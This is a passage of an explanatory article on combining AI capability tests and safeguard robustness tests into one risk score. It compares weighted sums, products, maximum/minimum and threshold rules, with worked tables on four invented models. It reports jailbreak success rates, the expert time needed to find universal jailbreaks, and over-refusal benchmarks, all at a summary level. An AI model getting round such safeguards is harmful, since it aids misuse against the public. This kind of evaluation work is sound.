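# How to combine capability and safeguard measurements into one AI risk score

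## What a combined risk score is and the four ways to form one

A combined risk score is a single number or verdict about an AI model, based on two kinds of test. One measures how much harm the model could do or help someone do, and the other measures how well its safeguards hold. Companies, governments and independent testers mostly run these tests separately and publish the results in different units, so combining them requires a rule. With the same two measurements, a model can rank as the safest in a group under one rule and tie for most dangerous under another.

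Statisticians call an index like this a composite indicator, a single figure built from several measurements that have no common unit. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD prepared with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers familiar examples that rank countries on competitiveness, innovation, globalisation and sustainable development. People who score AI models face much the same problems of weighting and averaging but have less experience with them.

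### The two kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at hazardous tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report on how developers run these evaluations, lists the usual hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The cheapest tests are question sets on subjects such as laboratory biology. In more expensive tests, novices work through part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

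In one capability evaluation, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break into a simulated computer network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the result measures capability alone, and AISI warns that it does not reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on.

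A safeguard evaluation leaves the protections on and measures how hard they are to get past. These protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests, running separate monitors that screen conversations, and banning malicious users. Testers try jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's test results, reports the chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds. As of early December 2026, that chance was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

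How reassuring a 2.9% success rate is depends on how many times an attacker can try. If attempts succeeded independently of one another, an attacker who made 24 would have about an even chance of getting through. Partly for this reason, some testers measure effort instead. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time in the biological domain rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so the stronger safeguards made the attack slower and more expensive but did not prevent it.

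The capability score, c, measures a model's ability at hazardous tasks from 0 to 1, where higher means more dangerous. The safeguard score, s, measures the strength of the protections from 0 to 1, where higher means better protected. The safeguard failure rate, f = 1 − s, is the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards let through. Gray Swan's 2.9% converts directly to f = 0.029, but somebody has to decide how to convert seven hours of expert effort before it can enter a formula. Both inputs also have to concern the same hazard, so nobody should combine GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy, which is about hacking, with its 2.9%, which is about biological weapons.

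The evidence suggests that safeguards do not reliably improve with capability, so it seems clear that neither measurement can stand in for the other. For models released up to October 2025, AISI compared scores on a standard science benchmark with robustness to attack and found an R² of 0.097, which means that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. According to AISI, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological hazards and found that models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted a persistent attacker. Twelve models is a small sample, however, and the study's measures were still weakly to moderately correlated.

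### Why people want one number

Suppose one model is more capable and another is easier to jailbreak. Jin and colleagues complain that regulators currently cannot tell which should worry them more, because existing tests cover different steps of a misuse attempt, on different models and scales. A combined score is one way to decide, and people use such scores for at least four purposes.

The most visible use of a combined risk score is ranking models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that scores 18 models on four categories of risk and can include a measure of capability in the result. Grouped by developer, the scores range from 73.5 out of 100 for Anthropic to 17.9 for Mistral, with higher meaning safer. Such rankings quickly lead to plain claims about which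 model is safest. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model of its day because it had the lowest score on one risk index, where lower means safer.

A score can also show change over time. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers worldwide, publishes a Risk Index next to separate Capability and Safety Scores. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest Risk Index reached by any model had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control, as *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* recounts. By August 2026 a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had risk indices rising "severalfold". A percentage rise in an index means something only if the index has a true zero, which is a matter of how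 its makers chose the scales. Letter grades avoid that problem and are coarser. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has xAI falling from a D to an F since the previous winter and Meta rising from a D to a D+. (That index grades companies on their safety practices, so it is a cousin of the combined risk score rather than an example of one.)

Release decisions are a different use because they require a yes or no. A developer that has found a dangerous capability needs to know whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches that company policies take. Some policies specify the safeguards required for a given capability. Others require a second assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

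The most demanding use is estimating expected harm, which is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over all outcomes. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A ranking would help little here, because an insurer who knows only that one model is riskier than another does not know what to charge for either.

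Regulators and developers will keep having to make decisions based on both capability and safeguard measurements, so it seems more useful to ask which rule they should use to combine them than whether they should have one. Some of the people closest to the measurements think that nobody should combine them. Jin and colleagues report separate entries for knowledge, defence and harm, and refuse to reduce them to one figure because adding up an ability estimate, totals from a scoring rubric and a proportion would be meaningless. That is right about the raw numbers, but it is less clear that it rules out every way of combining them. The same paper compares models by expected harm, which combines how often a model complies with how severe its output is when it does. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission, also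 says that a simple numerical score cannot give a complete picture of a model's risk. But the study recommends that regulators use capability and safety tests together to decide which models get the legal label "systemic risk", which is a combined judgement even though it contains no number.

### The four forms

An aggregation form is the mathematical rule that turns several measurements into one score. In the formulas below, R is the combined score, and a higher value for either input means more risk.

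The weighted sum is the form most people would reach for:

R = w × c + (1 − w) × f

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much capability counts. When w is one half, R is the ordinary mean. Scorecards with percentage weights appear to work this way. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which marks companies' written safety policies, weights risk modelling at 40% and gives one company 14% on it.

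The product multiplies the two inputs:

R = c × f

One way to combine the capability and safeguard measurements is to multiply them, so the score is zero if either is zero. The Systemic Risk Index uses a variant of this, a weighted geometric mean. Emmerson and colleagues invert capability so that higher means safer, raise it and the safety score to powers that add up to one, and multiply the results. Visitors to the index's dashboard set the powers with a slider, and moving it can change the models' ranking substantially.

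A third form keeps one of the inputs and discards the other:

R = max(c, f) or R = min(c, f)

When higher inputs mean more risk, the maximum is the worse of the two values and the minimum is the better. The worst value can also be used to score results within a single test. Emmerson and colleagues gave each model several versions of every harmful request and let users count only its worst response to each request. Scores for the 18 models were 14 to 37 points lower with this method than with averaging.

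The threshold rule gives a verdict and no number:

Fail if c ≥ c\* and f > f\*; otherwise pass

The starred values are limits that someone has to set in advance. AI companies' safety policies often take roughly this form. To save money, Vanschoren suggests a staged version in which every model gets a cheap capability screen and generally only those above a set level get the expensive safety tests.

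These forms differ mainly in how they handle compensation, where a good value on one measurement offsets a bad value on another. For a very capable model with excellent safeguards, the mean is much lower than the capability score alone. The maximum equals the capability score, because that is the worse of the two, so the safeguards make no difference.

### Four invented models

The differences are easier to see with numbers. Consider four invented models, each written as a pair (c, f):

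- A is strong and well guarded: (0.90, 0.05).
- B is weak and unguarded: (0.10, 0.90).
- C is middling on both: (0.50, 0.45).
- D is strong and poorly guarded: (0.90, 0.60).

The mean in the table gives the two inputs equal weight. The threshold rule fails a model if c is at least 0.7 and f is above 0.10.

| Model | c | f | Mean | Product | Minimum | Maximum | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
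| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Pass |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Pass |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Pass |
| D | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Fail |

No form ranks any model as riskier than D, which is reassuring because D can do a great deal of harm and its safeguards let most attempts through. D is the only model that fails the threshold rule, but under the maximum it ties with A and B at 0.90, and C ranks as the safest.

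The rankings of the other three vary much more from method to method. B, which can hardly do anything dangerous, scores worse than C on the mean but better on the product. The results differ most for A and C, which tie at 0.475 on the mean, although C's score is five times A's on the product.

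## Choosing the scales and the direction in which they run

The values of c and f for the four invented models were already between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning more danger. Real test results come as pass rates, exam scores, grades and hours of effort, so someone has to convert them to that scale and direction. How they do this can determine which model looks safest, even before anyone chooses a rule for combining the inputs.

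### What each kind of scale allows

An ordinal scale gives only an order. A company that grades dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical may number the grades 1 to 4, but 1, 2, 5 and 50 would record the same information. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is a convention, so ratios are not meaningful. For example, 10°C and 20°C are 50°F and 68°F, so the second number is double the first only in Celsius. A ratio scale has a true zero, and only its unit is a convention. Seven hours of expert effort is 42 times ten minutes in any unit of time.

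An index is called meaningful if no permissible change of unit or zero can alter the ranking it gives. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indices pass this test for which kinds of data. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, uses Dutch pollution figures to show how a change of unit can reverse a ranking. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have eased. But if phosphorus is measured in units a tenth of the size, its figures become 3,060 and 3,100, and the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, here the square root of the two numbers' product, falls in both cases, from 253.5 to 249.0 in the original units and from 801.6 to 787.4 in the smaller ones.

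The general results look like this. They assume that the index responds smoothly to its inputs and never improves when an input gets worse.

| Scales of the inputs | What anyone may change | Index that keeps its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Interval, separate units | Zero and unit of each input | Only one that ignores all inputs but one |
| Interval, shared unit | Zero of each input, and the common unit | Weighted mean |
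| Ratio, separate units | Unit of each input | Weighted geometric mean |
| Ratio, shared unit | The common unit | Many, including both means |
| One interval and one ratio | Zero and unit of one, unit of the other | Only one that ignores all inputs but one |

A product gives the same ranking as an equally weighted geometric mean, because taking a root does not change the order of positive numbers. Multiplication suits inputs measured in different units, provided each has a true zero. If the inputs share a unit but have no true zero, an arithmetic mean is more suitable.

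The safeguard failure rate is fairly easy to scale. It is the share of attempts that get through, so zero means that none did, and 0.10 means that attempts get through twice as often as at 0.05. Capability is harder to scale because a model that knows nothing can still score above zero. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, it would score about 0.25 by guessing.

Some capability indices have no true zero at all. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, describes how the research group Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on one scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing. One common version gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

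P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. The data therefore fix neither the zero nor the unit, and θ lies on an interval scale. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, choose the usual convention, a bell curve of abilities centred on zero, which gives many below-average models a negative ability. Multiplying such a number by f would produce negative risks, and those risks would become more negative as the safeguards got worse.

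An ability estimate of this kind and a jailbreak success rate fall in the last row of the table. No smooth formula can use both and keep its ranking under every permissible change. Giving capability a meaningful zero and unit solves this problem, for instance by making c the probability that a novice with the model's help completes a hazardous task.

Taking the maximum of c and f involves no arithmetic, but it still requires a common scale, because somebody must judge whether an ability of 0.90 is worse than a failure rate of 0.60. The threshold rule compares each input only with its own limit, so ordinal scales are enough, as long as anyone who renumbers a scale also converts its limit. The results in the table don't apply to this rule because its verdict jumps at the limit instead of changing smoothly.

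### How rescaling changes the weights

Makers of composite indicators usually put their data on a common footing by normalising them. The OECD handbook lists nine ways to do so, of which two are especially common. Min-max normalisation sets the lowest value in the group to 0 and the highest to 1:

x′ = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Standardisation, which produces z-scores, measures how far each value lies from the group's average, in standard deviations:

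z = (x − average) / standard deviation

The next table applies both to the four models, with equal weights. In the last column, the group also includes a fifth model, E, at (0.30, 1.00), which is fairly weak and has no working safeguards.

| Model | Mean of c and f | Mean after min-max | Mean of z-scores | Mean after min-max, with E in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.475 | 0.500 | −0.28 | 0.500 |
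| B | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.10 | 0.447 |
| C | 0.475 | 0.485 | −0.23 | 0.461 |
| D | 0.750 | 0.824 | 0.62 | 0.789 |

A and C tie on the plain mean. Min-max scaling makes C the safest model and z-scores make A the safest, although the data and the stated weights are identical. Adding E moves B from a tie with A to safest of all, even though nothing about A or B has changed.

This happens because both methods divide each input by a measure of its spread, which works as a second set of weights. Min-max on the four models gives the same ranking as a weighted mean of the unnormalised inputs with 51.5% of the weight on capability. For z-scores, that weight is 48%. Adding E widens the range of failure rates, so each point of f counts for less and capability's share rises to 54%. Someone who reports "equal weights" after normalising has therefore used unequal weights that depend on which models are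 included.

Using ranks does not solve this problem. Suppose we rank the four models on each input, with 1 for the lowest risk and tied models sharing the average rank, and then add each model's two ranks. C is safest with 4, followed by A with 4.5 and B with 5. If D is removed, the other three all score 4. Welsch shows that ranks can also make comparisons over time circular. In an example with three invented pollutants, the second year looks worse than the first and the third worse than the second, yet the third looks better than the first.

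A fixed reference helps more. The handbook describes a version of min-max that keeps the lowest and highest values from a starting year, so later entrants cannot move the endpoints, though new models may then score above 1. Welsch also suggests external standards, but concedes that choosing them is always somewhat arbitrary. Even so, an arbitrary endpoint that everyone can see seems much better than one that can shift whenever someone releases a model.

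Multiplication is safer when units change. Multiplying every f by 100, to count failures per hundred attempts, also multiplies every product by 100, so the order stays the same: 4.5 for A, 9 for B, 22.5 for C and 54 for D. With the unnormalised mean, the same change raises B to 45.05 and D only to 30.45, so B ranks as the riskiest model.

Multiplication does not protect the ranking when a scale's zero point moves. In the original units, A's product is 0.045 and B's is 0.09. Suppose the testers discover that lucky guesses add 0.06 to capability scores and subtract that amount from every c. A's product falls to 0.84 × 0.05 = 0.042 and B's to 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036, which reverses their order. Min-max scaling is therefore unsuitable before multiplication, because it would give the best-guarded model in any group a failure rate of zero, and so a risk of zero, however many attacks its safeguards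 let through. Multiplying z-scores is even worse. C is below average on both inputs, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so C would rank as riskier than A and B.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that adding component scores makes sense only when differences on them have a common interpretation, a property he calls commensurability. Rescaling two scores to the same range, such as 0 to 1, does not give them this property. A gain of 0.05 on a legal test may still represent a different amount of improvement from a gain of 0.05 on a mathematical test, even if the two scores are weighted equally.

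Pollution indices can sometimes add different pollutants because scientists have estimated an exchange rate between them. Welsch cites an estimate that a kiloton of phosphorus over-fertilises water about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so one can add the two after converting. Nobody has measured such a rate between a tenth of a point of hazardous ability and a tenth of a point of safeguard failure. Reynolds's objection therefore applies most strongly to sums. It applies less to a product of two ratio scales, which needs no common unit, although he separately objects to multiplying percentages that come from different studies.

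### Multiplying levels

Many risk frameworks multiply levels. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out how the chipmaker NVIDIA scores the hazards of its AI products from 1 to 64:

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Observability here means how hard a problem is to detect or predict, so a higher value is worse.

If each factor took whole numbers from 1 to 4, the 64 possible combinations would give only 16 different scores. NVIDIA's own table is somewhat finer and allows 36. Likelihood runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Severity is the sum of a mark for how long the harm lasts and a mark for how fast it begins, and observability is the sum of a mark for detectability and one for predictability. Each mark is 0.5, 1 or 2, so severity and observability can each be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. No score can fall between 48 and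 64, yet the document's template shows a disinformation hazard with an initial score of 49.

The main difficulty is that different hazards tie for no good reason, and a finer grid would not remove it. A harm that is highly probable, permanent and instantaneous, but easy to detect and confined to known places, scores 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. A harm that is improbable, intermittent and fairly rapid, but hidden and random, also scores 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. They tie only because of how NVIDIA numbered its levels. If the likelihoods were numbered 1, 2, 3 and 5, the first harm would score 20 and the second 16. If they were numbered 1, 3, 4 and 5, the first would score 20 and the second 24. All three numberings put the likelihoods in the same order, and words like "low" and "medium" convey only an order.

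Simkin and colleagues write that the quantity of an individual risk gives little insight, and that relative levels across models and types of risk are far more valuable. But the renumbering changed those relative levels. The same problem affects how they credit safeguards. In the disinformation example, blocking toxic prompts lowers the likelihood, limiting how often people can use the system slows the onset, and watermarks make the output easier to detect. Together these reduce the score from 49 to 5, a drop of about 90%, but the scale cannot show that the risk fell by the same proportion.

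The framework is still somewhat useful as a checklist, because it makes engineers say which part of a risk each safeguard is supposed to reduce. For the multiplication to be valid, they would have to replace the levels with estimates that have true zeros, such as probabilities and amounts of harm.

### Which way the scores run

Because c and s run in opposite directions, averaging them without first reversing one would be a mistake. A would score 0.925 and B would score 0.10, and neither number would measure risk or safety. This mistake is easy to spot with two inputs, but harder to spot in a safeguard score that someone has already averaged from many benchmarks.

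Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, using 134 of the models to find out which benchmarks measure the same thing. Three of the benchmarks concern refusal. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests, and their scores correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77, because models that refuse a lot score well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but badly on OR-Bench-Hard.

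The three pairwise correlations, with their signs, average −0.18. A model that scores high on one of these tests therefore tends to score slightly lower on another, and averaging all three scores cancels much of what they measure. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scale raises the average correlation to +0.78. The researchers also tested how well 25 selected questions could reproduce the models' ranking on the full average. The reversal raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.96, using the same benchmarks and answers.

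The reversal makes the average coherent, but the score then measures strictness rather than safety, because a model gains by refusing harmless requests. That may be suitable for s if the only question is how much harm gets through, but someone who also cares whether the model is useful should keep over-refusal as a separate number. The study also found that a single underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, against 77% for three, which is a more general reason to keep several numbers. The sample is small by the standards of educational testing, and the authors are more confident that there are at least two factors than that there are exactly three.

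Once all inputs run the same way, one can write them in the risk direction (c and f) or in the safety direction (1 − c and s). For a weighted mean the choice makes no difference. Since s = 1 − f,

w(1 − c) + (1 − w)s = 1 − [wc + (1 − w)f]

The safety score is exactly one minus the risk score, so the model with the lowest risk always has the highest safety. The product does not behave like this:

(1 − c) × s = (1 − c)(1 − f) = 1 − (c + f − cf)

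The bracket is easiest to interpret if c and f are the probabilities of two independent events. Then cf is the probability that both happen, and c + f − cf is the probability that at least one does. The risk-direction product is high only if the model is capable and its safeguards fail, whereas the safety-direction product is low if either is true.

The risk product and the safety product must rank A and C in opposite orders of risk. Both models have c + f = 0.95, so the safety product for each is 0.05 + cf, and the model with the higher risk product, cf, also has the higher safety product. The same is true of any two models that tie on the unweighted mean, unless their products tie too.

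| Model | 1 − c | s | Mean | Root of the product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Higher scores now mean lower risk. C is the safest of the four by a wide margin, although it was the second riskiest on c × f, where A was the safest. A now scores barely above B, even though A's safeguards stop 95% of attempts and B's stop 10%. D is the riskiest on both scores.

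The minimum also depends on direction, because min(1 − c, s) = 1 − max(c, f). Taking the lowest safety value is the same as taking the highest risk value, so "use the minimum" can mean using the best input or the worst one. The minimum made A safest when the inputs measured risk, but it makes C safest and ties the other three when they measure safety. The threshold rule gives the same result in either direction, as long as its limits are converted and its inequalities reversed along with the inputs.

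For misuse, the AND version seems much closer to how harm happens, because an attacker needs both a model that can help and safeguards that let the help through. Multiplying safety scores instead gives a model with c = 1 the worst possible score even if its safeguards never fail, so its developer can't improve the score by protecting it better. An OR can be defensible, for example if thieves might copy the model and strip out its protections, since high capability is then dangerous whatever the current value of s. But anyone who multiplies safety scores is assuming an OR, perhaps without noticing. The Systemic Risk Index multiplies safety scores.

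### Whether the two scores belong together

Even with correct scales and a consistent direction, c must measure the right ability. General benchmarks are convenient because results exist for nearly every model, but they may not cover the ability in question. Epoch AI's index, for example, draws mainly on coding and mathematics, according to *Messier*. Public tests of the abilities that matter most for some hazards are much scarcer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, sorted by the kinds of capability and behaviour relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

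General ability is probably some evidence of hazardous ability, since a model that cannot program is unlikely to be a good hacker. But Simkin and colleagues note that MBPP, a public test of writing code, would need adapting before it could test for malicious code. Some developers also try to break the connection by training models to forget hazardous knowledge. If this works, it lowers the danger but leaves the mathematics score roughly unchanged.

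If general scores overstated hazardous ability by the same factor for every model, the ranking by product would stay the same because every product would be scaled equally, but if the factor varies, the ranking can change. Suppose D's 0.90 is a general score and its hazardous ability is really 0.20 because its developer removed the relevant knowledge. D's product then falls from 0.54 to 0.12, below C's 0.225, and D is no longer the riskiest model. General scores therefore seem reasonable for deciding which models to test further, but poor as the c in a formula.

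*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that two scores are directly comparable only if their tests have the same target, use the same rule to decide what counts as part of the tested system, and run under compatible conditions. Capability and safeguard tests often differ in all three respects. A capability test may give a model tools, hours of working time and no safeguards, while a jailbreak test sends single messages to the public chat product. The failure rate from the chat test is then weak evidence of how well the safeguards would contain the agent.

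Reynolds gives an invented example of multiplying results across such a gap. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that looks up its own sources. Even if both figures are right, a fifth of the final memos can be defective, because the product misses a controlling case on 20% of requests and neither study looked for missing cases. Reynolds proposes checking five things before combining two results: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For c and f, that means using the same version of the model, hazard, tools and definition of success, and measuring at roughly the same date. The only deliberate difference should be whether the safeguards are on.

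If testers blur that difference, a formula can count the same protection twice. Suppose they measure A's capability on the public version, which refuses 95% of the hazardous questions. A's capability then appears to be 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and multiplying by f again gives 0.00225, a twentieth of the correct product. Testers can also make the opposite error and count a model's lack of capability as protection. If they count an attack on B as successful only when the answer is accurate enough to be dangerous, they will record a failure rate of about 0.09 instead of the true 0.90, because B can rarely produce an accurate answer. B would then look almost as well guarded as A.

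Even when all five of Reynolds's items match, an overall failure rate can understate the risk. In another of his examples, reviewers catch 90% of errors on average but miss more in drafts from the strongest systems, whose errors are harder to spot. Safeguards on AI models may well fail more often against skilled attackers in the same way. Suppose testers make 100 attempts on A, 90 crude and 10 expert, and only five succeed, all expert. The overall failure rate is 0.05, but the rate for expert attempts is 0.50. If only experts could turn the model's answers into real harm, the relevant product for A is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, twice C's 0.225. Testers can check for this only if they record who or what made each attempt and publish separate failure rates for skilled and unskilled attackers.

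## Adding: weighted sums and averages

Adding is the most familiar way to combine several measurements. In *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, Munda and Nardo (2005) treat the weighted sum as standard practice for composite indices and argue that most people who use it misunderstand their weights. People usually choose a weight to express how important a measurement is, but in a sum a weight can only set how much of one measurement offsets a given change in another.

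### What a weight means in a sum

Take the weighted sum of capability and the safeguard failure rate, R = w × c + (1 − w) × f. Suppose a developer makes a model more capable by an amount Δc and wants to strengthen the safeguards just enough to keep R where it was. The two changes have to cancel:

w × Δc + (1 − w) × Δf = 0

Δf = −[w / (1 − w)] × Δc

The fraction w / (1 − w) is the substitution rate, the amount by which the failure rate must fall for each unit of added capability to keep R unchanged. With equal weights, the substitution rate is 1, so 0.10 more capability requires a failure rate 0.10 lower. With w = 0.75, it is 3, so the failure rate must fall by 0.30. The substitution rate doesn't depend on c or f, so it is the same for every model. For other formulas, it is the slope of R with respect to c divided by the slope of R with respect to f, and it usually differs from model to model.

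Model A, at (0.90, 0.05), has 0.40 more capability than model C, at (0.50, 0.45), and a failure rate 0.40 lower. When w, the weight on capability, is 0.50, these differences cancel and the two models tie at 0.475. If w is slightly higher, A becomes the riskier model, and if it is slightly lower, C does. The ranking of model B, which is weak and unguarded, is just as sensitive. B is the second riskiest of the four models when w is 0.50 and the safest when w is 0.55, though few people could say why they prefer one of those weights to the other.

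Munda and Nardo use an invented sustainability index to show that the OECD's 2003 advice to give more significant components greater weight does not fit a sum. In the index, a country can make up for a one-point fall in its percentage of protected species with an extra €100 million of GDP, which is €100 per head in a country of a million people. If the index switches from total GDP to GDP per head, the ratio of the species weight to the GDP weight must drop from 100 million to 100 to keep the same trade-off, even though species matter as much as before. Even after normalising, a weight depends on the units and range of the measurements as well as on the importance of what is measured.

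According to Munda and Nardo, only one method gives the weights in a sum an unambiguous meaning. Someone takes two cases that differ on two measurements, adjusts one value until the cases seem equally good or bad, and solves for the weights. An index with n measurements needs n − 1 such judgements, plus the condition that the weights add up to one, so one judgement should be enough for c and f.

Trying this on the invented models shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose an expert judges risk by how many of 100 misuse attempts end in dangerous help, and reads c as the chance that an answer is good enough to be dangerous once it gets past the safeguards. For A, 5 attempts get through and 90% of the answers are good enough, which makes 4.5. A model with a capability of 0.60 would be equally risky if its failure rate were 0.075. Putting both models into the formula gives

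0.90w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.60w + 0.075(1 − w)

so w is about 0.08. Now the expert does the same with D, at (0.90, 0.60), where 54 attempts in 100 end in dangerous help. A model with a capability of 0.60 would match that at a failure rate of 0.90, and solving the equation for this pair gives w = 0.50. The expert has been perfectly consistent, and the two answers still require weights that differ by a factor of more than six.

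When weights are meant to express importance, Munda and Nardo recommend methods based on pairwise majority voting, in which one case beats another if it does better on measurements that carry more of the total weight. These methods need only ordinal scales, but they may lose information about the size of the differences. They are also of little use for a score with two inputs, because the input with more weight decides the ranking whenever the two inputs disagree. With w above one half, A would rank as riskier than C even if A's safeguards never failed.

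### Whether a constant rate fits misuse

The expert's two answers conflict because a weighted sum assumes something the expert does not believe. Decision theorists discuss such assumptions as preference independence, which holds when the trade-offs among some of an index's inputs never depend on the levels of the others. With only two inputs, the condition is weak. It requires little more than two things most people would accept: that a lower failure rate is safer at every level of capability, and that lower capability is safer at every failure rate.

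A weighted sum of the raw scores requires a stronger kind of independence. A given change in the failure rate must change risk by the same amount for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, which seems wrong for misuse. Suppose an update weakens the safeguards on both A and C, so that ten more attempts in every hundred get past them. Both means rise by 0.05, and the models still tie, at 0.525. But nine of A's ten extra answers would be dangerous, compared with five of C's. The same update to B would also raise its mean by 0.05 but would add only one dangerous answer.

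Averaging works even less well at the extremes. A model with no hazardous ability and a failure rate of 0.95 has a mean of 0.475, the same as A's. Its developer could bring the score down to zero by building perfect safeguards, without preventing any harm. D's developer, by contrast, gets too little credit for safeguards that would prevent a lot of harm. Cutting D's failure rate from 0.60 to 0.05 would reduce the number of dangerous answers per hundred attempts from 54 to 4.5, or by 92%, but the mean would fall only from 0.75 to 0.475, or by 37%. If developers care about their scores, a sum gives them the same reward for the same cut in failure rate, however capable the model is.

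The assumption is more reasonable when capability and weak safeguards cause harm by separate routes. For example, capability might do harm mainly through theft of the model, and weak safeguards mainly through abuse that needs little ability, such as harassing messages. Adding them would then be defensible, although setting w would still require an estimate of how much harm comes by each route. Adding is also the right way to total the expected harm from different hazards, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, if the estimates use the same unit. That is different from adding capability to safeguard failure within a single hazard.

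### How an average can hide a failure

In a sum, good results on minor tests can also offset a disastrous result on a vital one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a short proof of this. It is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, which can transcribe nearly every word correctly and still drop the minus sign from a payment, but the argument applies to any weighted average.

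A weighted average can rank a system that completely fails a critical test above one that does better on it, and no choice of positive weights can prevent this. Suppose each system has scores between 0 and 1 on two or more tests, with higher meaning better, and the weights are positive and add up to one. The critical test has weight v. System X scores 0 on the critical test and 1 on every other test, so its average is 1 − v. System Y scores b on every test, so its average is b. If b is above 0 and below 1 − v, X has the higher average even though Y does better on the critical test. Such a b always exists because v is below 1.

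With six equally weighted tests, for example, X averages 0.83. It would rank above a system that scored 0.80 on all six.

The proof shows that such pairs can exist but doesn't show how common they are among real systems. It also applies beyond sums, since almost any index that lets measurements compensate for each other will sometimes rank a system higher despite a worse result on a critical test. For example, the square root of the product is 0.32 for a system with scores of (0.10, 1.00) and 0.20 for one with scores of (0.20, 0.20), so multiplying does not prevent masking either.

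In a weighted sum, a score of zero on one test lowers the total by at most that test's weight, which is often small, whereas it would reduce a product to zero. This limit shrinks as an index adds tests. With six equally weighted tests, total failure on one lowers the score by 16.7 points out of 100, and with 65 it lowers the score by 1.5. Adding tests makes a scorecard look more thorough, but it can make each serious failure harder to see in the total.

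Lonkar still recommends using composite scores to rank systems that have already met separate limits on critical errors, but not to decide whether a system is acceptable. That seems right for AI models too, although it leaves open how to rank the models that pass.

### Scorecards that add

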